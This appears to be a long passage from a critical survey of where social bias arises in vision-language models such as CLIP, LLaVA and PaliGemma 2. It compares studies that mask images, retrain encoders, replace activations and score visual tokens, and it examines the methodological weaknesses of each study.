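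Some of this gap would arise by chance. To see how much, Weng and colleagues split the men's pictures into two random halves and compared them the same way, which gave a score of 0.278. The same split of the women's pictures gave 0.359. On a second dataset, PASCAL-Sentence, the random splits scored 0.341 and 0.381, about half the gender score of 0.763, so the results from that dataset are less certain.

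The researchers then removed gender information from one input at a time, either by masking the pixels showing people or by replacing "man" and "woman" in the text with "person".

| Change | Bias on COCO | Bias on PASCAL-Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.434 | 0.763 |
| Mask people in the picture | 0.967 (−33%) | 0.664 (−13%) |
| Use "person" in the text | 1.212 (−15%) | 0.720 (−6%) |

Masking the people in the picture reduced the bias about twice as much as changing the words. To measure how much of this reduction passed through the image encoder, the team left the picture unchanged but set the encoder's attention layers to the state they had for the masked picture. This produced about 53% of the effect of masking the picture itself. The fusion layers also carried more of the effect from the picture than from the text, with reductions of 18% and 13% respectively on COCO.

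However, masking a person removes clothing and pose as well as gender. It could also make GLIP detect fewer objects of every kind. If false detections of handbags fell from 3% to 1.5% for men and from 5% to 2.5% for women, for example, the gap would halve but the ratio would stay the same.

In a second experiment, the researchers used a face detector and a gender classifier to paste a face of the opposite gender over each face in a picture, then averaged the image features from the original and edited versions. This reduced bias by 22% on COCO and had little effect on GLIP's ability to find objects. Similarly averaging text features from the original wording and a version with the gender words swapped reduced bias by 8%.

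The image side contributed more in both experiments, but the task made this likely. GLIP's text input was a list of object names, such as "teddy bear", "handbag" and "fork", which contains little information about gender to remove. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that such simple text probably influenced the result. A question about whether a man is a nurse gives the language side much more information about gender.

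### Retraining one encoder at a time

Another approach is to retrain each side of a model in turn, with the other side frozen, and see which change reduces bias more. Kavuri, Karanam and colleagues (2025) did this in *Freeze and Reveal* with PaliGemma 2 and the smaller of the two OpenAI CLIP models discussed earlier.

The researchers tested both models on VisoGender, a set of photographs of people at work. Some show one person with an object related to the job, and others show two people, such as a worker and a client. The gender gap is the difference between a model's accuracy in identifying men and in identifying women. The table gives results for the two-person photographs after they retrained the models on examples that contradict gender stereotypes.

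| Retrained part | CLIP gap | CLIP accuracy | PaliGemma 2 gap | PaliGemma 2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 points | 56% | 45 points | 68% |
| Text side only | 17 points | 57% | 7 points | 75% |
| Image side only | 8 points | 58% | 18 points | 56% |
| Both | 7 points | 63% | 10 points | 81% |

Retraining the image encoder reduced the gap more in CLIP, while retraining the text side reduced it more in PaliGemma 2. Kavuri and colleagues conclude that these are the more biased parts of the two models.

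CLIP's starting gap is uncertain because the paper gives it as 30 points but also gives accuracies of 41% for men and 65% for women, which differ by 24. Retraining the image side has the advantage with either figure, but the improvement from retraining the text side would be 7 points instead of 13 if the gap were 24.

The gaps are also misleading without the accuracy figures. In a second method, the researchers retrained CLIP on stereotypical examples, recorded how its weights changed and subtracted a multiple of that change from the original weights. When they changed only the text encoder, the gap on pictures of two people fell to 8 points, but accuracy fell to 6%. The model was almost always wrong about both men and women, which left little room for a gap. Similarly, retraining PaliGemma 2's image side with the first method reduced the gap on pictures of one person from 33 points to 3,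 but accuracy fell from 63% to 40%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

A third method retrained the models on about a third of the training examples, chosen by how closely they resembled a set of examples that contradict stereotypes. Retraining the image side again left a smaller gap than retraining the text side in CLIP, while retraining the text side left the smaller gap in PaliGemma 2. But the improvements were much smaller. On pictures of two people, CLIP's gap was 30 points before retraining, 29 after retraining the image side and 37 after retraining the text side.

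### What the retraining teaches

The training examples came from CelebA-Dialog, a collection of celebrity portraits with captions about fringes, glasses, beards, smiles and age. Kavuri and colleagues used these features to label each portrait as stereotypical or not. None of the labels were about occupations, so the training didn't directly teach either model that men can be nurses.

The training captions contain words such as "he", "she" and "gentleman", so they gave the models practice in matching faces with gendered words. After the researchers retrained PaliGemma 2's text side, its accuracy on pictures of one person rose from 63% to 99%. The gap in accuracy between the two groups had to shrink, because a model that is almost always right about both can't have a large gap. The model may have become better at naming a person's gender without changing its association between women and nursing.

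Even a fair reduction in bias after retraining one part of the model wouldn't prove that this part was the source. CLIP matches images to text by the similarity of their vectors. If the vectors for pictures of women lie too close to the vector for "nurse", a developer can correct this by moving either the image vectors or the text vector. Retraining shows where a correction works best, which may not be where the model learned the stereotype.

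PaliGemma 2's text side is also much larger than its image side, with 2.5 billion parameters against 0.5 billion, so retraining the text side can change the model's behaviour much more. Kavuri and colleagues suggest that this explains the difference from CLIP, whose two encoders are closer in size.

*Language Bias in LVLMs* (2026) examines language bias in general, the tendency to follow the text rather than the picture. Freezing the image encoder while training LLaVA-NeXT, a successor to LLaVA-1.5, made the model worse overall but hardly changed how its language bias developed. This suggests that language bias doesn't depend on adjusting the encoder during that training, though the encoder could still contribute through what it learned earlier. The paper also reports less language bias in Qwen2.5-VL than in LLaVA-1.5 and attributes this to a stronger image encoder, but the two models also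 have different language models and training data.

### Replacing activations in LLaVA

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence for the language side in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*. They applied mediation analysis layer by layer to eight LVLMs, including two sizes of LLaVA-1.5, using photographs from FACET and COCO.

For a photograph of a female nurse, they first asked "Is there a female nurse in the photo?" and then "Is there a male nurse in the photo?" They saved the activations of a chosen layer for both questions. Then they asked the second question again, but replaced the layer's activations with a mixture of 40% from the first question and 60% from the second. The effects are:

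$$\text{total} = Y(1, M_1) - Y(0, M_0)$$
$$\text{indirect} = Y(1, M_1) - Y(1, M_0)$$
$$\text{direct} = \text{total} - \text{indirect}$$

Y is the model's score for answering "yes". The first item in brackets is the question, with 0 for the original and 1 for the version with the opposite gender. The second is where the layer's activations come from. In practice, $M_0$ in the indirect effect is the 40% mixture.

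In LLaVA-1.5-7B, changing the gender in the question lowered the score for "yes" on FACET by 0.1155 (a total effect of −0.1155). Mixing in the original activations at layer 31, the last layer of the language model, recovered 0.0755 of that drop, or 65% (an indirect effect of −0.0755). The remaining −0.0400 is the direct effect.

| Layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Indirect effect | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
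| Language model, layer 0 | −0.0384 | 33% |
| Language model, layer 16 | −0.0685 | 59% |
| Language model, layer 31 | −0.0755 | 65% |
| Image encoder, layer 0 | −0.0390 | 34% |
| Image encoder, layer 8 | −0.0395 | 34% |
| Image encoder, layer 15 | −0.0404 | 35% |

These six shares add up to about 261% because the same signal passes through one layer after another and each measurement counts it again. The table therefore doesn't show that layer 31 causes 65% of the bias and the other layers cause the remaining 35%.

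A single share can also exceed 100%. At layer 31 of LLaVA-1.5-13B, the indirect effect was −0.165 and the total effect was −0.148, which gives a share of 111%. The direct effect is therefore +0.017, in the opposite direction. Mixing in the original activations raised the score by more than changing the gender had lowered it.

The rise from 33% to 65% could come from the 40% mixture rather than from more bias in later language layers. With a 40% mixture, the layers that follow can still respond to the rest of the changed question, and an early layer has more of them after it. Replacing a language layer's whole output would have given every later layer exactly what it received for the original question, so the share would have been 100% at any depth.

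### The image encoder never receives the question

Zhao and colleagues changed gender only in the question and kept the photograph the same. This design favours the language layers, because the changed word enters the model there.

It also means that the figures for LLaVA's image encoder should be zero. The encoder receives only the photograph, so its activations are the same for both questions, and mixing them shouldn't change the answer. But the table shows a share of about 34% at every image layer, and in LLaVA-1.5-13B the figure is about 78%.

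These figures can't represent gender information passing from the changed question through the image encoder. They look more like an error or constant offset in the calculation, because they barely vary with depth. On COCO, the effects for all 24 image layers in the 7B model differ only at the sixth decimal place. One of the paper's checks on the same model gives an effect of zero for the first and last image layers.

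For InstructBLIP, another LVLM in the study, the image encoder results are close to zero. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the model's connector, called a Q-Former, but any encoder that receives only the photograph should give zero when the photograph stays the same and the question changes. For the same reason, the larger image share in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, about 44% on FACET, isn't evidence that its image encoder contributes more to the bias.

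To compare the two sides, researchers would also need to change the person in the photograph while keeping the question the same. The whole effect of that change would pass through the image encoder, because the picture reaches LLaVA's language model only through that encoder.

### A correct answer counts as an effect

The experiment also doesn't separate stereotypes from ordinary recognition of gender. If the photograph shows one female nurse, the right answer to "Is there a male nurse in the photo?" is no. A model without stereotypes should give a much lower score for "yes" when the question changes from female to male. The better it recognises gender, the larger the total effect will be.

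InternVL3.5 had one of the largest total effects in the study, −4.94 on FACET. That could mean it recognises gender well, rather than that it is unusually biased. A test for stereotypes would have to compare occupations, for example by checking whether the model mistakes female electricians for men more often than it does female nurses.

The units make comparisons between models harder still. Zhao and colleagues describe the effects as differences in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. But when they measured LLaVA-1.5-7B both ways, the total effect was −0.115 for probabilities and −0.89 for logits. The −0.1155 in the main results therefore appears to be a difference in probabilities, but −4.94 can't be, because such differences must lie between −1 and 1.

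Zhao and colleagues write that their method locates where replacing activations shifts the answer, not how bias arises. When they used standard statistical methods to estimate how much of the effect passes through each layer when no activations are replaced, the result was close to zero.

### A large effect is a poor guide to intervention

A large indirect effect may not identify the source of a bias, because weakening a layer with a large effect doesn't always change the bias much. Zhao and colleagues tested six layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B by reducing some of the weights in each layer to 70% of their original values. They report a correlation of only 0.33 between a layer's indirect effect and the change in the bias score. Layer 16 of the language model had the second-largest indirect effect, but weakening it changed the score by 0.003. Weakening the first layer of the image encoder changed it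 by 0.183, about as much as weakening layer 31 of the language model.

Across the six layers, the values printed in the paper give a correlation of about −0.18 between the size of the indirect effect and the change in score. Layers with larger effects therefore tended to change the score slightly less, but six layers are too few to establish even the direction of this relationship.

The paper interprets its bias score inconsistently. It defines the score as the average probability of "yes" when the question names the wrong gender, so a higher score should mean more mistakes, yet it counts an increase as a reduction in bias. Weakening the last image layer also raised the score by the same amount, 0.161, at every strength tested. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the intervention may not have reached that layer, but then the score shouldn't have changed. They also warn that weakening the image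 encoder may damage the model's vision rather than remove its bias. Developers therefore can't use this test to decide which side to correct.

### Language priors as a cause

Another argument for the language side is that bias comes from the language prior, which may lead a model to write "she" for a male nurse even when its image encoder has correctly represented him as a man.

In *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026) give this explanation for bias about disability. They asked 15 LVLMs to describe 200 synthetic photographs of people, first with a neutral prompt and then with prompts saying that the person may have a disability. In their example, the neutral prompt produces a description of a person at a desk in a calm, professional workspace. When the prompt mentions mental health disorders, the same person is described as withdrawn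 and tense.

Another language model compared each pair of descriptions and flagged claims that the picture didn't support. It found such claims in 94% of the pairs from Google's Gemma-3-4B and 76% of those from Pixtral-12B, but only 3% of those from GPT-4o. GPT-4o's figure is low partly because it refused to give a full description in 42% of cases.

Panda and colleagues argue that the models understood the pictures but relied too heavily on associations learned from text. This is plausible, since the photograph stayed the same and only the prompt changed. But this design also guarantees that any difference between the descriptions starts with the prompt. The researchers left examining the models' activations and attention to future work.

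The prompt also encourages some speculation by requesting a description "considering they may have" a disability, and the models may have been following that instruction. When the researchers used a prompt designed to prevent unsupported claims, the flagged share fell from 94% to 32% for Gemma and from 76% to 8% for Pixtral. The models could still make the association, but the prompt's wording affected how often it appeared in their answers.

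The images also affected how much the models speculated. Given the same disability prompts, which didn't specify race or gender, the models speculated most about White men and least about Black women.

### When a model sees correctly but answers wrongly

Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Images*, tested language priors more directly, although not for social bias. They gave five LVLMs sentences with a missing word, such as "Some women are playing __ on the beach". The matching picture shows women playing soccer and men playing volleyball, but the sentence alone may suggest volleyball.

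They also asked each model simple questions, such as "Are the women playing soccer?", to check whether it had understood the picture. Even when a model answered all of these correctly, it filled in the blank less accurately if the text alone strongly suggested another word. Accuracy dropped by 1.8 to 7.8 percentage points, depending on the model.

This shows that a model can have the right visual information and still give the answer the text suggests. But such mistakes were uncommon, since accuracy stayed at about 90% or higher even with the strongest language priors. Some comparisons also involved few examples; the largest drop in accuracy was between groups of 43 and 99. Fang and colleagues add that this kind of language bias is harder to find in stronger models.

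In *ViD*, Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026) try to counter language priors by changing attention, the mechanism that determines which tokens influence one another. Their method gives visual tokens more influence on the words the model writes. They report that it improved LLaVA's gender bias score on FACET from 0.9274 to 0.9928, where 1 is best.

That score isn't reliable evidence. The formula in the paper gives 0 for the right gender and 1 for the wrong one, which would make 1 the worst score. The paper also says it excludes answers without a gender, but in one setting LLaVA named a gender for only 9 of 5,000 pictures and still scored 0.9994. No average of nine zeros and ones can equal 0.9994, so the calculation must have counted thousands of answers without a gender as unbiased.

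When the researchers blocked information in the picture from reaching the text, LLaVA named a gender for 244 of the 5,000 pictures. It answered "male" for 154 of those, or 63%, although the full set showed equal numbers of men and women. This is consistent with a male default in the language model, but LLaVA gave no gender for the other 95% of the pictures.

### Pictures can bring back bias

Language priors aren't the whole explanation, because replacing a written description with a picture can make a model more biased. In one experiment, *Edu-MMBias* (2026), a benchmark of social bias in educational settings, compared GPT-4o's judgements based on written descriptions with its judgements based on images. Bias was negligible with text but much higher with images, especially for race, socioeconomic status and health. Two earlier results support this. In the blank-image test, models had higher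 bias scores with real scenes than with a white picture, and the models that Rezaei and colleagues tested gave fewer neutral answers with pictures than with text.

These findings show that pictures can trigger bias, but not that the image encoder contains it. The language model may contain the stereotype and have learned to avoid expressing it in response to words but not visual tokens. *Edu-MMBias* favours this explanation and describes images as a way around safeguards built for text.

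### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Model | What the researchers changed | What they measured | Side with the larger effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | GLIP | People in the picture or gender words in the text | Objects reported by mistake | Image |
| Kavuri and colleagues | CLIP | Weights on one side | Gap in accuracy between men and women | Image |
| Kavuri and colleagues | PaliGemma 2 | Weights on one side | Gap in accuracy between men and women | Language |
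| Zhao, Wang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5 and others | Gender in the question | Score for "yes" | Language |
| Panda and colleagues | 15 LVLMs | Mention of disability in the prompt | Unsupported claims | Language |
| *Edu-MMBias* | GPT-4o | Picture instead of written description | Distance from an even split | Image |

Which input each study changed explains much of the pattern. Panda and colleagues changed only the text, as did Zhao, Wang and colleagues, and both groups found that the language side mattered more. *Edu-MMBias* replaced text with pictures and found that the pictures mattered. Weng and colleagues changed both inputs, but masking a whole person is a much larger change than replacing a word in a short list.

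There is no reason to expect the balance in CLIP to hold for LVLMs, because their architectures differ. CLIP compares the outputs of two encoders and can't write an answer, while LVLMs such as PaliGemma 2 and LLaVA write answers with a language model much larger than their image encoder. That language model gives stereotypes learned from text another way to affect the result.

The tasks differ in how much they rely on each side. Finding a fork in a photograph depends mostly on vision, whereas describing someone's character or state of mind depends heavily on what the language model associates with a few visual details. The metrics also measure different kinds of bias, from false reports of handbags to speculative remarks about disability.

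A fairer comparison would use one LVLM and change gender in the image and in the question separately, keeping everything else the same. It would also compare occupations, so that recognising gender correctly wouldn't count as bias. None of these studies did all of this.

Even then, there might be no single answer. Suppose a model incorrectly outputs that a man is not a nurse, only because its image encoder detects that he is male and its language model links nurses with women. Removing either one would correct the mistake, so each side would appear to contribute 100%. Weng and colleagues found a weaker overlap of this kind in GLIP, where changing the picture and the text together reduced bias by less than the sum of the reductions from changing each alone.

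## The argument that internal processing needs its own analysis

Whether a stereotype comes from CLIP's captions or from Vicuna's text, the model still has to turn it into an answer about a particular photograph. Ji and colleagues argue that research has largely neglected this step. Jiang and colleagues, for example, attributed stereotypes to training data and pretrained components, but that attribution doesn't explain how a model comes to deny that a man in a photograph is a nurse. Weng and colleagues had made a similar complaint in 2024.

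Ji and colleagues propose that models use different parts of the picture for different groups. They first noticed this in heatmaps, coloured overlays that mark the areas contributing most to an answer. From these, they observed that LLaVA relies more on the face when the nurse is a man. If this is typical, gender influences the model's answers about male nurses more than it should.

A few heatmaps can't establish a pattern across thousands of photographs, so the researchers developed a way to measure it. They find the visual tokens that contribute most to the model's answer about the job, then test whether those tokens alone reveal the person's gender.

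### Scoring the visual tokens

The model first answers a neutral question, such as "Is there a nurse in the image?" Let $z_{answer}$ be the logit for its answer. Inside the language model, each token is a vector with thousands of components, called channels. For channel k in layer l, with values $F^{l,k}$, Ji and colleagues calculate the gradient:

$$G^{l,k} = \frac{\partial z_{answer}}{\partial F^{l,k}}$$

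The gradient measures how much the logit would change if the channel's value rose slightly. They average it over all the tokens to get one weight per channel, $\alpha_{l,k}$. The score of visual token i is then

$$A^l_i = \max\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_{l,k}F^{l,k}_i\right)$$

They average each token's scores over several layers and keep the tokens whose average exceeds a threshold.

Here is an invented example with one layer and two channels, whose weights are 0.5 and −0.2:

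| Visual token | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Weighted sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Face | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Wall | 0.5 | 3 | −0.35 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the uniform and the face stay and the wall goes.

Ji and colleagues used layers 10 to 12 in the 7B models and 10 to 14 in the 13B models. They based this choice partly on *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, 2024). That study blocked attention between parts of the input and measured how much this hurt LLaVA's answers. It found that information about the objects relevant to a question reaches the question's tokens in the middle layers. However, it covered only questions the models answered correctly, and left out most simple yes/no questions. Ji and colleagues ask yes/no questions and want to explain mistakes, so the same layers may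 not be the best choice.

### How reliable are the scores?

Gradients can also misidentify what a model uses. In *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025) tested heatmaps by removing pixels from the image, starting with those the heatmap ranked as most important. If the heatmap is accurate, the model's support for its answer should fall quickly, giving a low deletion score. They also added the same pixels to a blurred image, which should restore the answer quickly if the heatmap is accurate, giving a high insertion score.

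On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the standard gradient method, Grad-CAM, scored 0.65 to 0.69 on deletion and 0.37 to 0.59 on insertion across four sets of questions. A method that searches for the most influential pixels by altering the image scored 0.29 to 0.40 on deletion and 0.81 to 0.97 on insertion. Xing and colleagues designed this method to do well on deletion and insertion, so the comparison favours it. Ji and colleagues also use a modified form of Grad-CAM that averages over several layers, which may work better than the standard form.

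A token's position can also be a poor guide to the information it carries. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan et al., 2025) found that CLIP's encoder typically produces three to five tokens per image with unusually large vectors. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, these tokens receive about seven times as much attention as the others. They mostly carry information about the whole image or its main subject rather than their own patch. A token from the wall behind a nurse could therefore contain information about the nurse, so a heatmap highlighting the wall wouldn't necessarily mean that the model had ignored the nurse.

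The next step in Ji and colleagues' method avoids this second problem because it tests what the kept tokens contain, regardless of where they are in the image.

### Asking about gender with fewer tokens

Suppose the photograph shows a male nurse. In Round 1, the model receives all the visual tokens and the question "Is there a male in this image?" In Round 2, it receives the same question with only the kept tokens. If it answers yes in Round 2, the researchers add a counterfactual round, in which they ask "Is there a female in this image?" with the same kept tokens. A model that answers yes to both questions has not recognised the person's gender.

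The answers determine a fairness score for the photograph:

| Round 1 (all tokens) | Round 2 (kept tokens) | Counterfactual round | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | +1 |
| Yes | Yes | No | Conf₁ − Conf₂ |
| Yes | No | Not asked | +1 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| No | Yes | No | −1 |
| No | No | Not asked | Conf₂ − Conf₁ |

Conf₁ and Conf₂ are the model's confidence in its answers in the first two rounds. A high fairness score is supposed to mean that the tokens used to judge the job reveal little about gender.

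Suppose the model answers yes with a confidence of 0.90 in Round 1 and 0.75 in Round 2, then answers no in the counterfactual round. The kept tokens still show that the nurse is a man, so the second row applies and the score is 0.90 − 0.75 = 0.15. Now suppose the photograph shows a female nurse and the kept tokens mostly represent her uniform. The model recognises her as a woman in Round 1 but not in Round 2, so the third row applies and the score is 1.

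Because scores jump from 0.15 to 1, a group's average depends heavily on how many photographs fall into the rows worth +1. If four of ten photographs of male nurses score 1 and the rest score 0.15, their average is 0.49. If six of ten photographs of female nurses score 1 and the rest score 0.15, their average is 0.66, so a difference of two photographs creates a gap of 0.17.

The paper defines confidence as the average logit of key answer words such as "yes" and "no", but gives the fairness score a range of −1 to 1. Logits have no fixed range, so the researchers must have rescaled them in a way they don't describe.

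### The results for four LLaVA models

Ji and colleagues tested the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-1.6 (also called LLaVA-NeXT). They cropped the FACET photographs to show one person each, which gave 49,551 pictures covering 51 occupations. For each model, they report the 12 occupations with the largest accuracy gaps, in separate lists for gender, age and skin tone.

For gender, both gaps are the men's figure minus the women's. These are some of the results:

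| Model | Occupation | Accuracy gap | Fairness score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Electrician | 0.287 | 0.523 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Referee | 0.123 | 0.132 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Nurse | −0.100 | −0.150 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Teacher | −0.071 | −0.219 |
| LLaVA-1.6-13B | Teacher | 0.190 | 0.310 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Machinist | 0.235 | 0.007 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Dancer | −0.625 | −0.015 |

LLaVA-1.5-7B answered the referee question correctly 12.3 percentage points more often for men, and men's average fairness score was 0.132 higher. The tokens behind its answers therefore seem to have revealed gender less often in pictures of male referees than of female ones. For nurses, accuracy and the average fairness score were both higher for women.

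In all 48 gender results, the group with the higher accuracy also had the higher fairness score. That group was men in 35 results and women in 13, so the pattern isn't simply because men usually get higher fairness scores. In all 96 results for age and skin tone, the group with the highest accuracy had a higher fairness score than the group with the lowest accuracy.

This complete agreement is surprising, since some of the fairness score gaps are so small that chance should have reversed a few. The paper gives no confidence intervals. The results also cover only the occupations with the largest gaps, so they don't show whether the pattern holds for the other 39.

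The sizes of the gaps don't match nearly as well. Dancers had by far the largest gender gap in accuracy, 62.5 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5-13B, but almost no gap in fairness score. The correlation between the sizes of the two gaps, calculated from the published values, is 0.31 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 0.14 for LLaVA-1.5-13B, −0.09 for LLaVA-1.6-13B and 0.62 for LLaVA-1.6-7B. Without machinists, the correlation for LLaVA-1.6-7B falls to 0.16.

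If relying on gender caused the mistakes, larger differences in reliance should generally produce larger differences in accuracy. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that these differences agree only in sign. They suggest that one token can carry information about both gender and occupation, as a token showing a nurse's dress might. Their method keeps or drops whole tokens, so it can't separate the two kinds of information.

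### Recognising gender affects the score

The fairness score also depends on how well the model recognises gender. If the model gets the person's gender wrong in Round 1, the photograph can't score +1, whatever the kept tokens contain.

Suppose the kept tokens reveal gender equally well for male and female nurses. Photographs average 0.6 when the model recognises the gender in Round 1 and −0.4 when it doesn't. If it recognises every woman but only 85% of the men, the women's average is 0.6 and the men's is 0.85 × 0.6 − 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.45. The gap is −0.15, the same as LLaVA-1.5-7B's result for nurses, even though the model used the same kind of information for both groups.

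This could also explain why the signs match. A model might recognise a woman's gender more reliably when she is a nurse, and a man's when he is an electrician. That would also be a stereotype, but the job would be affecting how the model judges gender, whereas Ji and colleagues are trying to show that gender affects how the model judges the job. Reporting the Round 1 accuracy for each group, or using only photographs that the model got right in Round 1, would help to separate these explanations.

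Another difficulty is that the token scores seem to explain whichever answer the model gave. If LLaVA more often answers "no" when asked whether a man is a nurse, more of the men's scores will explain that "no". Even an unbiased model might use different parts of a picture to reject a label than to accept it. A fairer test would compare the scores for male and female nurses whom the model identified correctly.

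The study also lacks a control with randomly chosen tokens. Removing most of an image gives the model an unusual input, and the model may answer no in Round 2 because it can't interpret what is left. The score would count this as fair. If the same number of random tokens produced similar gaps, the gaps would be weak evidence of which information the model had used to judge the job.

### Differences between the photographs

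Photographs of men and women in the same job may differ in ways that have nothing to do with gender. If the male nurses in FACET more often wore plain scrubs or stood partly out of view, a model could recognise them as nurses less often without relying on a stereotype. Poor visibility could also make their gender harder to recognise, which would lower their fairness scores and make the two gaps match.

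*Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma et al., 2025) measured how much such features differ between genders in FACET. A classifier that received only a list of the objects in each picture predicted the person's gender correctly 70.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Another classifier that received the pictures with the person blacked out was right 62.1% of the time.

They then tested whether these features affect measured bias. They asked questions such as "Does this person have the ability to work independently?" and calculated how much more often a model answered yes for men than for women. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on FACET, blacking out 10% of the objects changed this gap by 19% on average, and blacking out 30% changed it by 55%. Slightly blurring the background changed it by 24%. These are relative changes, so a 24% change in a gap of 4 percentage points would be about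 one point.

Hirota and colleagues used whole photographs, whereas Ji and colleagues cropped theirs to the person. Cropping removes much of the background, but it leaves clothing, pose and any tools the person is holding.

The results for teachers are evidence against explaining everything this way. LLaVA-1.5-7B was more accurate for female teachers and LLaVA-1.6-13B for male teachers, although both received photographs from the same dataset. The gap in fairness scores also reversed. A simple difference in visibility should have affected both models in the same direction, but the models may have reacted differently to the same clothing or pose.

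*Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) introduced PAIRS, a set of parallel images showing people of different genders and races in identical surroundings. Applying Ji and colleagues' method to these images would make the comparison cleaner by removing most of the differences in setting.

Even then, the fairness score would only show that the important tokens contain information about gender, not that the model used it to judge the job. To test that, researchers would need to change the gender information inside the tokens, keep everything else the same, and see whether the answer about the job changes.

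### Stereotypes in the occupation words

Ji and colleagues also looked for bias in how the models represent words. They took middle-layer vectors for an occupation ($h_n$) and for a group word such as "female" ($h_s$), and calculated a measure they call text sensitivity bias (TSB):

$$TSB = 1 - \cos(h_n,\ h_n - h_s)$$

A higher value is supposed to mean that the occupation is more closely associated with the group. The gender results follow familiar stereotypes. "Nurse", "dancer" and "cheerleader" leaned towards "female" in all four models, while "boatman", "electrician" and "referee" tended to lean towards "male". Since occupations lean in different directions, the words "female" and "male" alone can't produce this pattern.

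The results for skin tone and age are much less convincing, because "dark" and "young" scored highest for nearly every listed occupation. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, "dark" scored highest for all 12 occupations in the skin tone list, including judge, waiter and farmer, and exceeded "light" by a similar amount each time (0.017 to 0.032). "Young" scored highest for all 12 occupations in the age list, even for farmer, where it scored 0.530 against 0.484 for "older".

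This looks more like a property of the words "dark" and "young" than a set of stereotypes about jobs. The formula makes such a result likely because, unlike cosine similarity, it depends on the length of the group word's vector. When the two vectors are equally long and 60 degrees apart, TSB is 0.50. Lengthening the group word's vector by 20% at the same angle raises TSB to 0.64. A group word with a longer vector could therefore score higher for every occupation.

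One way to correct for this is to compare each occupation with the average occupation. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, "young" exceeded "older" by an average of 0.044. The difference was about 0.02 larger than average for gymnasts and motorcyclists, 0.02 smaller for firemen, and almost exactly average for farmers. Some of these deviations may reflect real stereotypes, such as gymnasts being young, but they are small, and the study didn't test whether they affect the models' answers.

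### Is internal processing a separate origin of bias?

Ji and colleagues conclude that social bias comes partly from "the model's internal reasoning patterns", and not only from the training data. Their experiment can't establish this, because they compared four models that had already been trained on images and captions, and didn't vary the training data.

The uneven use of information could itself come from the training data. If most captioned pictures of nurses show women in uniform, a model is trained extensively to recognise a nurse from a woman's uniform and very little to recognise a male nurse. It may then treat a man's face as evidence against the label "nurse". This would produce the same pattern the study reports, even though the model had learned all of it from its training data.

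*A survey on bias in machine learning research* (2023) notes that a model's predictions may be biased even when its data aren't, and calls this algorithmic bias. How much algorithms contribute to bias is disputed. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a philosophical paper, describes the debate as often acrimonious and full of misunderstandings. The paper lists algorithm design and model building, along with data collection, as stages where bias can arise.

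For example, suppose women make up 60% of the nurses in a training set, and a model has learned this proportion correctly. When a picture shows a nurse from behind, the model assigns "she" a probability of 0.6 and "he" a probability of 0.4. If it always writes the more probable word, it will write "she" every time. The increase from 60% to 100% comes from the rule for choosing words rather than from the training data.

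To show that processing contributes separately to bias in LLaVA, researchers would have to keep the training data fixed and change something else, such as the architecture, the training objective or the rule for choosing words. Ji and colleagues didn't do this. In the comparison of 131 CLIP models, architecture had no significant effect on bias, but those tests measured associations in encoders rather than the answers of complete LVLMs.

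Their results are therefore better evidence about how bias operates than about where it comes from. They don't fully explain even how it operates, because the study didn't separate the model's reliance on gender from its ability to recognise gender.

### Why the pathway may matter anyway

Ji and colleagues could best reply that developers need to know how a model produces a biased answer, wherever the bias came from. A developer who uses someone else's model often can't see or change the original training data, and retraining is expensive. Finding the part of the model that carries the bias could allow a cheaper repair.

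Analysing internal processing could also help to diagnose bias that the final answers don't show. Lan, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) found in *Unveiling the "Fairness Seesaw"* that LVLMs often chose a fair answer, such as "both", while giving one group a much higher probability than another. A test that recorded only the chosen answers would have missed this.

*Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (An, Jang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest support for internal repair. The team attached a sparse autoencoder to the last layer of an encoder. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each vector as a longer list of values, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the original vector. This sparsity makes each value more likely to correspond to a recognisable feature.

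The researchers looked for values that were active for at least 90% of the examples from one group but not for the other groups. They set the strongest of these "social neurons" to zero, reconstructed the vector and mixed it with the original. They did not change the encoder's weights.

They tested CLIP by using prompts about occupations to search for faces and measuring how far the gender mix of the top 1,000 results was from even. An even mix scores 0, and a 70–30 split scores about 34.

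| CLIP model | No change | Image encoder changed | Text encoder changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 33.5 | 21.5 | 16.2 |
| ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 31.5 | 20.4 | 27.6 |

Changing the text encoder worked better in the smaller model, and changing the image encoder worked better in the larger one. A developer couldn't have worked out which encoder to change from knowing that both models had learned from web captions. An and colleagues also applied the method to InternVL2, an LVLM. The share of questions on which the model answered yes at significantly different rates for men and women fell by 40 to 50%, while its general abilities stayed about the same.

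However, a successful repair doesn't require this kind of analysis. On the smaller CLIP model, two methods that don't identify social neurons reduced the score for occupations to 10.2 and 14.5, lower than An and colleagues' best result of 16.2. Their method has the advantage of showing which features it removes, but it selects them because they respond to a group, not because they cause a stereotype.

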